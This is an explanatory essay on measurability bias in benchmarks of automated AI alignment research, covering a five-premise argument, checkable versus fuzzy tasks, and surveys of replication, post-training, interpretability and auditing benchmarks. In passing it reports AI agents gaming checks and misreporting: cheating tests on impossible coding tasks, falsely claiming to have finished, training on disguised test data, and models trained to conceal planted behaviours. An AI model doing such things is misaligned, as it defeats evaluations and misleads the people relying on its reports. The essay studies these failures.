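# Measurability bias in benchmarks of automated AI safety research

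## The argument and the terms it needs

Measurability bias is the tendency to test, reward and improve what is easy to score at the expense of what is not. It has become a practical concern in AI safety research because developers now give parts of that research to AI agents, which are programs, built around a language model, that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer. Such an agent can spend a night trying one training method after another on a small language model and produce a model that scores better on a benchmark of deception. There is no comparable score for the earlier decision about whether that benchmark was the right thing to work on.

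According to the measurability bias argument, if scores guide the automation of safety research, the parts that have scores will speed up, while the parts that need judgment, which safety may depend on, will lag.

### Alignment research and the agents that do it

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking whether they do. Much of it is hands-on work, in which researchers train a model not to flatter its users, attack it with hostile prompts, or search its internal computations for signs of lying. Some of it is closer to planning and argument, such as working out how a system could come to deceive its developers, deciding which experiment would bear on that question, and judging what to conclude from a set of results.

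The word "alignment" has several definitions, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that they are not all compatible. A common one covers an AI system's goals, values and behaviour. But scientists largely do not know what goals or values today's systems have, if they have any, so in practice much research uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This choice is sensible, but it is arguably also a small case of measurability bias, since behaviour is the part of the fuller definition that researchers can observe.

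AI safety research is the wider field, which also includes robustness (whether a system keeps behaving as intended on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and assurance (determining whether a system performs as expected). Capability research makes AI systems able to do more.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such agents at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and describe them in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Each agent works in a loop, without needing a person to supervise. It reads the literature and the results so far, picks a method, writes the code, trains a model, receives a score from a separate evaluator and starts again. People pick the failure to attack and pick or build the benchmarks for it before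 the agents start, and refine what the agents found afterwards. Chen and colleagues present this as a division of labour.

### Benchmarks, proxies and hill-climbing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. The rule may be mechanical, such as a match with an expected answer, or it may use a second language model to grade the first model's free-form text. One kind of deception benchmark puts a model under pressure and counts how often it states something it knows to be false.

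A developer can use a benchmark score to compare two models on the same tasks, or as a target to raise by changing the training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the second use as routine in capability research. Researchers train a model, evaluate it against a benchmark, update the training process and repeat. Repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise a score is called hill-climbing. It is like walking in fog and taking any step that leads upward, which will probably get the walker to a top but can't show whether it was the right hill.

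In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why evaluation has so much influence over what developers can automate. A developer can train an AI system directly on an evaluation signal. Even without this training, a developer who can tell good work from bad can improve the system by trial and error. Carlsmith calls the extreme case a "number go up" domain, where one crisp quantity serves for both training and evaluation.

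In this debate, "benchmark" can mean a test that scores a model's honesty (a deception benchmark) or one that scores an agent's skill at research (a benchmark of automated research). When an agent is assigned to raise a model's honesty score, that score is used to measure both the honesty of the trained model and the skill of the agent that trained it. Using one score for both saves a lot of work, but any gap between the score and the model's actual honesty also makes the agent's grade inaccurate.

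There is always some gap, because the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property one cares about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes the usual structure as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts, then reduce the model's responses to numbers. Part of the original idea can be lost at either step.

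*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that to benchmark alignment, one must already have formalised the true objective that the system is meant to approximate. Anyone with a reliable measure of the distance between proxy and objective would use it to design a better proxy. Nobody has such a measure for complex cases, so the paper concludes that benchmarking them is circular. This problem seems real for human values at large, but it applies much less to narrow, well-specified tasks, where the paper allows that one may be able to check whether a proxy captures the goal. Alignment benchmarks fall at different points between these two extremes. It is fairly easy to see whether a model gives in to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a harmful request past its training), but not whether it would behave well once nobody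 could correct it.

### Why automate safety research

In August 2026 Anthropic argued that AI systems are starting to take part in building their successors, and that safety research can "keep pace" only if alignment work is increasingly automated. The reasoning is that if AI labour speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few, safety research falls further behind. Carlsmith thinks this looks like "a recipe for disaster", unless making the systems safe takes little work or developers hold capabilities back.

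His second reason would hold even without a race. An AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder to build safely than a superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability), and probably much easier. Once it exists, it can help with building a superintelligence safely. Developers already plan to use automated capability researchers to reach more capable AI, so a similar intermediate step for alignment is a natural idea.

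In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a research podcast interview, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, pictured agents taking over one type of task after another while people moved to whatever remained. He wanted 99 or 99.9 percent of tasks automated in order to multiply research output by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand. The share has to be this high because the remaining human work limits the gain. If agents take over a share *f* of the work, measured in human hours, and every task still has to be done, output per human hour rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). That limit is a thousandfold at 99.9 percent but only a doubling at 50 percent, however fast the agents work.

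Speeding up safety research is also not enough if research that makes AI systems more capable speeds up just as much. Differential acceleration means speeding up safety research more than capability research. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), identifies the key question as whether researchers can automate alignment as fast as capabilities. Because progress in the two fields has no common unit, the note clarifies that what matters is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems at that level arrive.

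Proposals for differential acceleration tend to focus on making AI systems better at skills that alignment research is short of, such as philosophical or conceptual reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects several such proposals and argues against the general approach. According to the post, AI systems reason badly about messy conceptual questions and are unreliable where no ground truth exists, and these weaknesses plausibly hold back capability research too. If so, fixing them would leave less time for everyone else's safety work. The post accepts that some philosophical skills may help alignment more than capabilities, but questions whether anyone can train those skills alone. This is a problem for anyone who accepts the argument about measurability bias, because the obvious remedy is to train agents in judgment,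 which the post warns against.

### The five premises

Research judgment is skill at choosing what to study, planning how to settle the question and seeing where an argument fails. People in the field often call this "research taste", which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes as an intuitive sense of which ideas might work. A task is checkable if its result can be judged reliably by a test, a proof or expert agreement.

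1. Safety research contains judgment tasks that are hard to check.
2. Benchmarks score mainly the checkable tasks and cannot readily score judgment.
3. Developers automate first what benchmarks score, at the expense of the rest.
4. Gains on checkable tasks do not carry over to judgment.
5. Safety depends on the judgment tasks.

The conclusion is that automation led by benchmarks speeds up the checkable part of safety research and neglects its core.

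Premise 1 is largely conceptual. It depends on what "hard to check" means and whether anything in safety research fits that meaning. Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI name three candidates: inferring from proxy results how a system will behave where it matters, combining pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions, and steering a body of research.

The first half of Premise 2 is empirical, because one can read the benchmarks and count what they cover. The second half, that benchmarks cannot readily score judgment, is harder to settle because it is about tests nobody has built yet. UK AISI has asked researchers for benchmarks that include "tasks without uniquely verifiable solutions, like research advice". It treats this coverage as missing, which supports the premise, but assumes that somebody could supply it, which counts against the premise. Coverage of checkable tasks also has gaps.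 Anthropic concedes that some alignment failures may be so rare, or so new, that no benchmark exists for them.

Premise 3 joins two empirical claims that deserve different degrees of confidence. One, that developers start with what they can score, is nearly uncontroversial. Chen and colleagues list measurability first among their reasons for choosing their problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic project that picked an "outcome-gradable" task, and adds that most alignment research today is not outcome-gradable. A careful experimenter would choose a task that can be scored for the first trial of a new kind of agent, so these choices do not show neglect.

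The contested claim is in the words "at the expense of". Wen and colleagues expect the opposite effect, with automation of well-specified problems giving people more time for vaguer and riskier work that needs human judgment. For premise 3 to hold, the scored work must use up something scarce, such as computing power, money or the attention of senior researchers, faster than it frees researchers' time. The blog post *Alignment and AI progress* even treats the pull of benchmarks as an opportunity. It proposes building general alignment benchmarks now, so that automated researchers can later optimise for them just as they would for capabilities.

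Premise 4 is also empirical, and it could fail in two ways. Agents that become good at checkable research might also develop better judgment, or the checkable research might itself help even if the agents' judgment stayed poor. Carlsmith puts much weight on the second possibility, since large amounts of automated experimentation could test and strengthen the methods people use to evaluate research that experiments cannot reach. The first possibility is harder to test because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, we can't directly measure whether skill has carried over to the judgment task if nobody can grade performance on it. Premise 4 therefore becomes harder to test the more premise 1 holds.

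Premise 5 is mostly conceptual, because it depends on what one thinks safety requires. Bowkis and colleagues hold that the end product of an automated alignment programme is an overall safety assessment, meaning a calibrated judgment, based on all the evidence, of how likely a model is to be dangerous. If that is right, safety depends on at least one judgment task almost by definition, since somebody has to weigh the evidence before a model goes into use. This does not mean safety depends on judgment at every stage. Carlsmith reports that some people he meets think conceptual alignment research is nearly the only kind that matters, while others think it hardly matters. He guesses that developing expert-level automated researchers mainly requires experimental work of the sort already under way, with harder conceptual work coming later.

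Anthropic also raises the possibility that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste, which would weaken premise 5 as it applies to choosing ideas. But volume helps only where something can sort the good attempts from the bad, and Anthropic itself says that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Designing a trustworthy evaluation also requires judgment.

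The conclusion needs all five premises. Without the first, benchmarks would have nothing to miss. If benchmarks could score judgment, following them would lead a developer towards it. If automation freed researchers instead of absorbing them, more researchers would be available for the unscored work. If progress on checkable tasks carried over to that work, it would improve anyway. If safety did not depend on the judgment tasks, neglecting them would do little harm.

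An argument that needs five premises can be weak even when each one is plausible. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). The joint probability is somewhat higher because premises 1 and 2 tend to be true or false together, since whatever makes a task hard to check also makes it hard to benchmark. Most of the premises can also be partly true. Judgment might carry over in part, or benchmarks might draw away only a little effort. A weaker conclusion would then still hold, that benchmark-led automation shifts safety research towards work it can score without depriving other work of the effort it needs.

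## What makes a research task easy or hard to check

Premise 1 is that safety research contains judgment tasks that are hard to check. Almost everyone in this debate accepts some version of it, but they disagree about what makes a task hard to check. The answer determines how much of safety research the premise covers.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. One kind is "number go up" work, which tries to improve a metric, such as a language model's loss (how badly it predicts internet text). Capability researchers have many such metrics, and alignment researchers have some, such as how often a model flatters its user or exploits a loophole in its tests (reward hacking).

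Carlsmith compares a second kind of work to normal science, such as biology or physics. Numbers matter there too, but a scientist reading a colleague's paper also has to judge, without a formula, whether the experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits earlier data and what to try next. Carlsmith still thinks people evaluate this kind of work fairly well, because the sciences have made clear progress and recognised experts agree about much of it. He attributes that success to empirical feedback, meaning the new evidence that experiments keep supplying, and to formal methods, meaning the mathematics and logic that let people verify an argument step by step. Fields with less of either do worse. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

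On this view, much alignment research is normal science, and so is much capability research, which also takes taste and careful interpretation. The two fields therefore differ in degree.

In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much. The main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people think, argue and come to a view but can't check it against a known answer. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include criticism of approaches that nobody can test yet, accounts of how an AI system might come to cause harm, overall strategies, and the early proposals for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Researchers can now test some of the ideas about debate on real models. To allow for such changes, he counts research as conceptual only if no test is available by the time people need to evaluate it.

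Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how it can be evaluated, regardless of how difficult the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count because other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A casual guess about how AI companies will behave in twenty years does count.

Premise 1 therefore requires tasks where deep thought produces something that others have no good way to test. Showing that safety research takes deep thought is not enough. A task can also be hard to check without being hard to automate. Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy and notes that conceptual work might even be easier to automate in one respect, since nobody has to wait for an experiment to finish.

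### Whether the three categories are needed

One commenter on the essay called the three-way division an unnecessary distraction and argued that only the range from easy-to-verify to hard-to-verify progress matters. According to the commenter, people can judge an idea by looking for new outside evidence or by relying on their own sense of whether it is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know. Some people are much better at the second than others. In a science like biology, these people often work out the answer early from hints, then collect more and more direct evidence until everyone else has to agree. Philosophers have no such evidence to collect, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves.

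Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he thought it important to be clear about what makes verification easier or harder. He named empirical feedback and formal methods as among the most important factors. This seems right, because a bare scale can be used to rank tasks that people have already tried to verify, but not to judge a new task or work out how to make it easier to verify. The commenter's biology example also relies on empirical feedback, since outside evidence wins over the people with poor judgment. The objection does show that the three kinds of work lie on one scale, with no sharp boundaries between them.

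Another commenter raised what I think would be a harder problem to answer if the categories were about thinking. The commenter looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found that some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

The shorter figure apparently came from timing how fast the chemical left the gap between two cells and assuming it had been reabsorbed. The commenter believes most of it had drifted away instead. Repeating both experiments would reproduce both numbers, and the mistake would remain until somebody suspected that one group was not measuring what it thought it was.

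Carlsmith agreed that normal science takes a lot of this kind of thinking. But once somebody suggests that the chemical drifted away, an experiment could plausibly test the suggestion, so the work still falls outside his conceptual category. The commenter replied that a person can usually verify an AI system's report that an analysis lacks a key idea, but can't verify a report that nothing is missing.

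Carlsmith thought this was no worse than in other fields. A developer who asks an AI system for a more efficient model design also can't tell what better design it failed to suggest. The comparison works for proposing ideas, but less well for reviewing them. If a reviewer misses a flaw in a safety argument, people go on relying on an argument that is wrong, whereas missing a better design doesn't make the existing one any worse.

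### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, using terms from a 2024 post by Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Most research tasks fall between these extremes.

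A research task can be fuzzy for two reasons, according to *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 LessWrong post. The goal may be unclear, as when a researcher asks an agent to make a test "more realistic", or it may be clear but hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it. "Find every hidden trigger in this model" is a precise instruction, but an agent that finds three triggers can't show that there isn't a fourth.

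Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes something a bus. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise only if human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

Suppose each judge's error consists of a systematic bias *b*, which all the judges share, plus independent noise with variance σ². The average of *n* judges' ratings then has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*. Adding judges reduces only the noise term, so an agent that learns from the averaged ratings will learn the bias too.

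Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a medium that physicists once thought carried light waves, as evidence that scientists' judgment can be flawed in this way. Physicists widely accepted the aether in the nineteenth century without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Carlsmith uses relativity as an example of work that people could check. The two examples are compatible, because expert opinion was wrong for decades before experiment and mathematics corrected it. A task can be hard to supervise when researchers do it and easy to check a generation later, but a check that late is little use to someone who needs the answer now.

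In some cases, waiting for the answer is also dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that a lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be one component of fuzziness. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that failures eventually expose most bad work. Code that cheats its tests doesn't work, and a company with a bad head of marketing notices that it has no new customers. But a bridge's failure may come late and kill people, and alignment carries a similar risk. Whether a powerful model will do serious harm when it has a real opportunity is a clear question with an observable answer, but developers can't safely observe it, so they have to judge from proxies.

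How hard a task is to check also depends on who is checking. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that are easy for a specialist to supervise but hard for an outsider. *Benchmarking real work* predicts that an engineer who has just finished a job could judge an agent's attempt at it in under 5 percent of the time it took to do the job and prepare it as a test. Someone unfamiliar with the project would presumably need longer.

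People also check work by looking at where it came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook, which a reader can assess by examining the physics or by considering who wrote the book and how. Researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but this is harder to establish for an AI agent. The same paper can therefore be harder to check when an agent wrote it, because reviewers have to rely more on the paper itself.

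Leike, who now works at Anthropic, accepts much of this but is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task and reports little progress on such tasks, although his team's work on scalable oversight (using AI to help people evaluate work they struggle to judge alone) focused on them for much of 2025. But he argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment, and that in others they could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it became hard to exploit.

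### Executable, scorable and valid

Whether Leike's approach makes a task checkable depends on which of three properties "checkable" refers to. A task is executable if an agent can carry it out, and scorable if a fixed rule assigns a number to the result. The score is valid if it tracks what the researchers care about. A score makes a task checkable in the sense required for premise 1 only if the score is valid.

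A task often has some of these properties without the others. A computer can verify a formal proof of an unsolved conjecture, so the task of finding one is scorable, with a valid score, even if no agent can execute it. An agent can take just minutes to write an account of how AI systems might come to deceive their developers, but there is no agreed rule for scoring it.

Coding is a standard example of crisp work, but even a coding score can be invalid, because a test records a pass when a model cheats successfully. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports of how two models handled impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

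One of Leike's own examples led to a dispute of this kind. In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker one. Researchers measure the result as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score after weak supervision − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model scores 80 with correct labels but 75 after learning from the weak one, PGR is 15/20, or 75 percent. A commenter on Leike's post objected that anyone can compute this number but that it doesn't reflect the hard problem. Both could be right, because Leike mainly claims that the work can be scored, while the commenter objects that the score isn't valid. The formula needs correct labels, and the hard problem concerns tasks for which people can't supply them.

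The table below applies the three properties to five research tasks. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

| Task | Executable? | Scorable? | Is the score valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a linear probe for deception | Yes | Yes, by accuracy on labelled examples | For similar examples; uncertain elsewhere |
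| Deciding what the probe shows | An agent can write an answer | Only through a grader's opinion | Doubtful, because graders can share a mistake |
| Replicating a paper | Often | Yes, by agreement with the published results | For whether the result recurs, not for what it means |
| Designing a red-teaming scenario | Yes | Partly, by how often the target model misbehaves | Only if the scenario is realistic and tests something important |
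| Choosing between two research agendas | An agent can recommend one | By agreement with experts, or in hindsight | Doubtful, because experts disagree and nobody sees how the rejected agenda would have gone |

The answers differ least in the executability column. Leike reports that Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and can run standard workflows, such as evaluations and fine-tuning, mostly on its own. An agent can also produce a confident recommendation about research agendas, but its ability to do so is very little evidence that the recommendation is good.

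The two probe tasks show how quickly a check can stop being valid. To build the probe, a researcher collects honest and deceptive statements from a model and records the activations **x** for each. A training procedure then finds weights **w** and a constant *b* such that **w**·**x** + *b* tends to be positive for the deceptive statements and negative for the honest ones. The researcher tests the probe on statements that weren't used in training and gets, say, 95 percent accuracy.

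That figure is good evidence of whether the probe separates these two sets of statements, but much weaker evidence of whether it detects deception. If the deceptive statements all came from role-playing prompts, the probe may have learned to detect role-play. The researcher can test this with a routine experiment, by collecting deceptive statements that don't involve role-play. But there may be other explanations that nobody has thought of, and the researcher can't yet test the probe on a future model that deceives people for reasons of its own.

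Replication has a similar limit. Someone who repeated the measurement of the signalling chemical would get 1 millisecond again and earn full marks, even if the original interpretation was wrong.

### Judgment inside checkable tasks

Checkable tasks in the table can still require judgment. To run the probe, somebody has to decide which statements count as deceptive and which part of the model to examine. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated red teaming, a seemingly well-defined task in which agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results.

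An agent might save a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. The experiment would run without errors and return a number, but the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argued in the comments on Leike's post that fuzzy judgment can't be isolated from the rest of research and audited separately. An agent that writes a new codebase makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to flag, too many for people to double-check. Leike replied that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much, though he agreed that improving performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the biggest weak points of automated alignment. He also wrote in the post that decisions based on taste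 currently take up a very small fraction of his team's research time.

Leike is probably right about most of the decisions, but it can be hard to tell in advance which ones matter, and a file name looks like one of the least important. The share of time spent on a decision is also a poor guide to its importance, since naming a file takes a second and can spoil a week of results.

However, many of these decisions can be checked once someone questions them. A researcher who suspects the file name can change it and run the test again. Premise 1 therefore still holds, but more narrowly than it first appears to. Often one part of a task is hard to check, such as noticing that a test might have leaked or deciding how far a result generalises, while the rest may be easy to score.

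*Benchmarking real work* suggests measuring fuzzy skills indirectly, by giving an agent an ambitious research goal with a fairly clear outcome. The agent would have to set priorities and manage its resources, so poor judgment would tend to lower its final score. The method works only if that score is valid, and the post concedes that such tests could be very expensive.

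## Which safety research tasks existing benchmarks score

A safety research project has roughly six stages: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it, interpreting the result, and judging what the result means for whether a model is safe to use. For example, a team studying why models flatter their users might hypothesize that training on users' ratings causes the flattery, then compare models trained with and without those ratings. If benchmarks mainly score checkable tasks, as stated in the first half of premise 2, they should concentrate on running the experiment, with fewer covering the stages towards the start and end of the project.

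### How designers build a scorable research task

The flattery project can't go into a benchmark as it stands, because two good teams could approach it quite differently and nobody could rank their work. Turning it into a task with a score takes four steps. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) took all four for post-training, the phase of development that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

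1. **Fix the question.** PostTrainBench gives an agent one of four small raw models and one of seven target benchmarks, and asks it to raise the model's score. A flattery version would name one model and one kind of flattery.
2. **Fix the metric.** For most of the targets the metric is the share of correct answers, while a second model grades creative writing and health advice. The flattery metric might be how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects.
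3. **Hide the test data.** The final score should come from questions the model didn't see in training. This is hard to enforce when the agent can search the internet. Across 84 runs, an automated judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for contamination 12 times, and in one case the agent had renamed the functions in test problems and trained on them otherwise unchanged.
4. **Set a compute budget.** Each agent gets ten hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI. This makes comparisons fair and affordable, but it also keeps out expensive questions, such as whether a fix still works on a much larger model.

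Somebody makes most of the judgment calls in the first two steps, before the agent starts. They decide that flattery is worth studying, which model to study and what counts as flattery. The agent may need a lot of skill to use its ten hours well, but it doesn't have to decide whether dropping correct answers is the kind of flattery that matters.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from benchmarks of the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Rankings on one widely reported bias test matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. Two designers who both set out to reduce bias could therefore choose metrics that give their agents different goals.

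*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds tasks automatically. The pipeline searched recent conference papers and an existing evaluation platform, found 547 candidates and ended up with 281 tasks, 14.6 percent of them about safety. It dropped papers that offered a method of analysis but no reusable data, and tasks on which a model judge gave inconsistent verdicts. These rules are sensible, but they remove many fuzzy tasks by design.

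Gao and colleagues then trained agents on recordings of other agents doing these tasks, keeping only recordings that ended in a measurable improvement. Few recordings of hard maths tasks did, so the trained agent had few examples to learn from and stayed weak at competition maths. Maths answers are easy to check, so the shortage came from the difficulty of the tasks. But the same filter would also remove any work whose benefits nobody could measure.

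### Replication and post-training

Replication is convenient for benchmark designers because a published paper supplies the question, the metric and the expected answer. In the easiest version, an agent reruns code released with the paper. CORE-Bench is a benchmark of this kind. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025, and its maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

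*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder version, using 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference. For each paper, it selects the reported experiment that would establish the central claim with the fewest resources, and uses that experiment's result as the target. One target is an accuracy of 79.42 percent on a set of satellite images. The agent receives the paper, any materials its authors released, and the target, but not the exact configuration. It must install the software, work out the set-up and get a number within a stated tolerance of the target. A separate model traces the number to the run that produced it, and gives zero if the number was copied from the paper.

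This does test some judgment. The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and failed attempts used an average of only 29 percent of their computing budget. An agent that planned better would probably have scored better. However, the agents didn't have to decide what the paper's central claim was or which result would support it. Salunkhe and colleagues also removed papers without experiments, so a purely conceptual paper could not become a task.

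*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends replication to other sciences and scores parts of the work separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.72 percent on modelling and 69.35 percent on execution, but 52.76 percent on validation. Agents made substantial progress on building and running the experiments but had more trouble reproducing the key results and producing a workflow that could verify them. Developers can also train on replication scores. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) does this with one-hour tasks that a model grades against a rubric. All the agents tested in that study did worse on more recent papers.

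Post-training benchmarks leave the method open, which gives the agent more to design. In Rank and colleagues' benchmark, an agent raised a small Google model's score on a test of software tool use to 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. Google's version had to be good at many things, though, and Rank and colleagues describe the agents' work as "focused hill-climbing". None of the benchmark's seven targets measures alignment. Chen and colleagues applied a similar design to alignment failures.

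### Interpretability, auditing and attack generation

Interpretability researchers try to explain the computations inside a model. Ordinary models have no known correct explanation to score an answer against, so *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 84 small models built to carry out known programs, such as sorting a list or counting symbols. The agent is told which components matter (the model's "circuit") and has to explain what each one does. It looks at the components' activity, proposes an explanation, and tests it by altering a component and seeing what changes.

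The stronger agents usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations. More failures came later, when an agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed, or never settled the question. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 percent of its code ran without an error. These results are weak evidence against the idea that forming hypotheses is the hard part, although there are few plausible hypotheses about a model that only sorts or counts.

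Using real circuits instead means treating published explanations as the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found several problems with this. One earlier paper had labelled a component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 new examples the component attended most to that word only 42 percent of the time. An agent could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with a doubtful label. The model behind the agent also seemed to have memorized some published findings. An agent that designed its own experiments scored about the same as a model that read a fixed set of results, so either designing experiments added little on these tasks or the score couldn't detect what it added.

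Behavioural auditing means questioning a model to find out whether something is wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An investigator agent questions a model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any guess describes the planted behaviour.

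This is a fairly good test of forming hypotheses from evidence, and agents often failed it even when their tools turned up the relevant evidence. But it doesn't test two judgments that someone approving a model for release has to make. The agent makes ten guesses without having to say which it believes, and because every model has something to find, it never has to decide that it has looked hard enough and found nothing.

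Automated attack generation has an obvious metric, the share of attempts that make the target misbehave. Sheshadri and colleagues used it while building their benchmark. One system generated prompts meant to extract a confession, a second model picked out the ones that worked, and the researchers then trained the target models to resist them. A success rate is easy to compute but is a poor measure of whether the attacks matter, because a hundred variations on one trick can score as well as a hundred attacks that each exploit a different weakness.

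### Crowded and empty stages

The table places these tasks on the six stages according to what most affects the score.

| Task | Stages scored | Scoring rule | Latest result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a paper's released code (CORE-Bench) | Running | Match with known outputs | 78% on the hardest tasks; declared solved | *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* |
| Reproduce one machine learning result | Running, some design | Number within tolerance, traced to a real run | Best agents: 41% with everything released, 27% without the trained model, 15% without code | Salunkhe and colleagues |
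| Reproduce studies in several sciences | Running, some interpretation | Rubric | GPT-6 Astra: 59.08% on average, but above the 90% threshold on only 13 of 93 tasks | *PAPERBENCHX* |
| Post-train a small model (PostTrainBench) | Design, running | Score on a fixed benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8: 33.84; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 36.36 in a separate test; developers' own versions: 51.14 | Gao and colleagues |
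| Explain a known circuit | Hypothesis, design, interpretation | Match with the known program | Up to 79% of component roles and 83% of whole tasks | Khan and colleagues |
| Find a planted behaviour | Hypothesis, interpretation | Any of ten guesses is right | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Attack a model | Design, running | Share of attempts that succeed | Used to build AuditBench, not to rank agents | Sheshadri and colleagues |

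More benchmarks score running experiments than any other stage of research, and it is also the stage that developers most readily hand over to agents. Salunkhe and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide for themselves which results to trust. Some benchmarks score forming hypotheses and interpreting results, but mostly on tasks where the designers planted the answer.

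No row covers choosing the question or judging what a result means for safety. A few tests, including TASTE, do score models on their choice of research direction, and others score them on finding errors in arguments. But UK AISI says in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* that it knows of no prior work on the research-advice benchmark it has called for. Judging what a result means for safety is even harder to score, because the reliance on proxies that Bowkis and colleagues describe leaves designers with no correct verdicts on real models to use as an answer key.

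### How the count depends on what goes into it

AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning tasks, gives each agent 24 hours on a powerful chip and no starting code. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes it as covering the full research lifecycle, from generating ideas to analysing experiments. The agent has to do all of that, but its score on each task depends only on how well its final solution performs. One could therefore reasonably draw the table with AIRS-Bench filling most of the middle stages, based on what agents do, or hardly any, based on what the score reveals about each stage.

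PostTrainBench has the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page treats the combined score across 28 model-target pairs as a measure of broad post-training competence. That seems reasonable, but models can get similar scores by working in very different ways. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 27.80 after 522 rounds of training, about 21 percent of which helped. GLM-5.2 scored 29.52 after 140 rounds, of which 41 percent helped. GLM-5.2 seems to have chosen its experiments much better, but its final score was less than two points higher.

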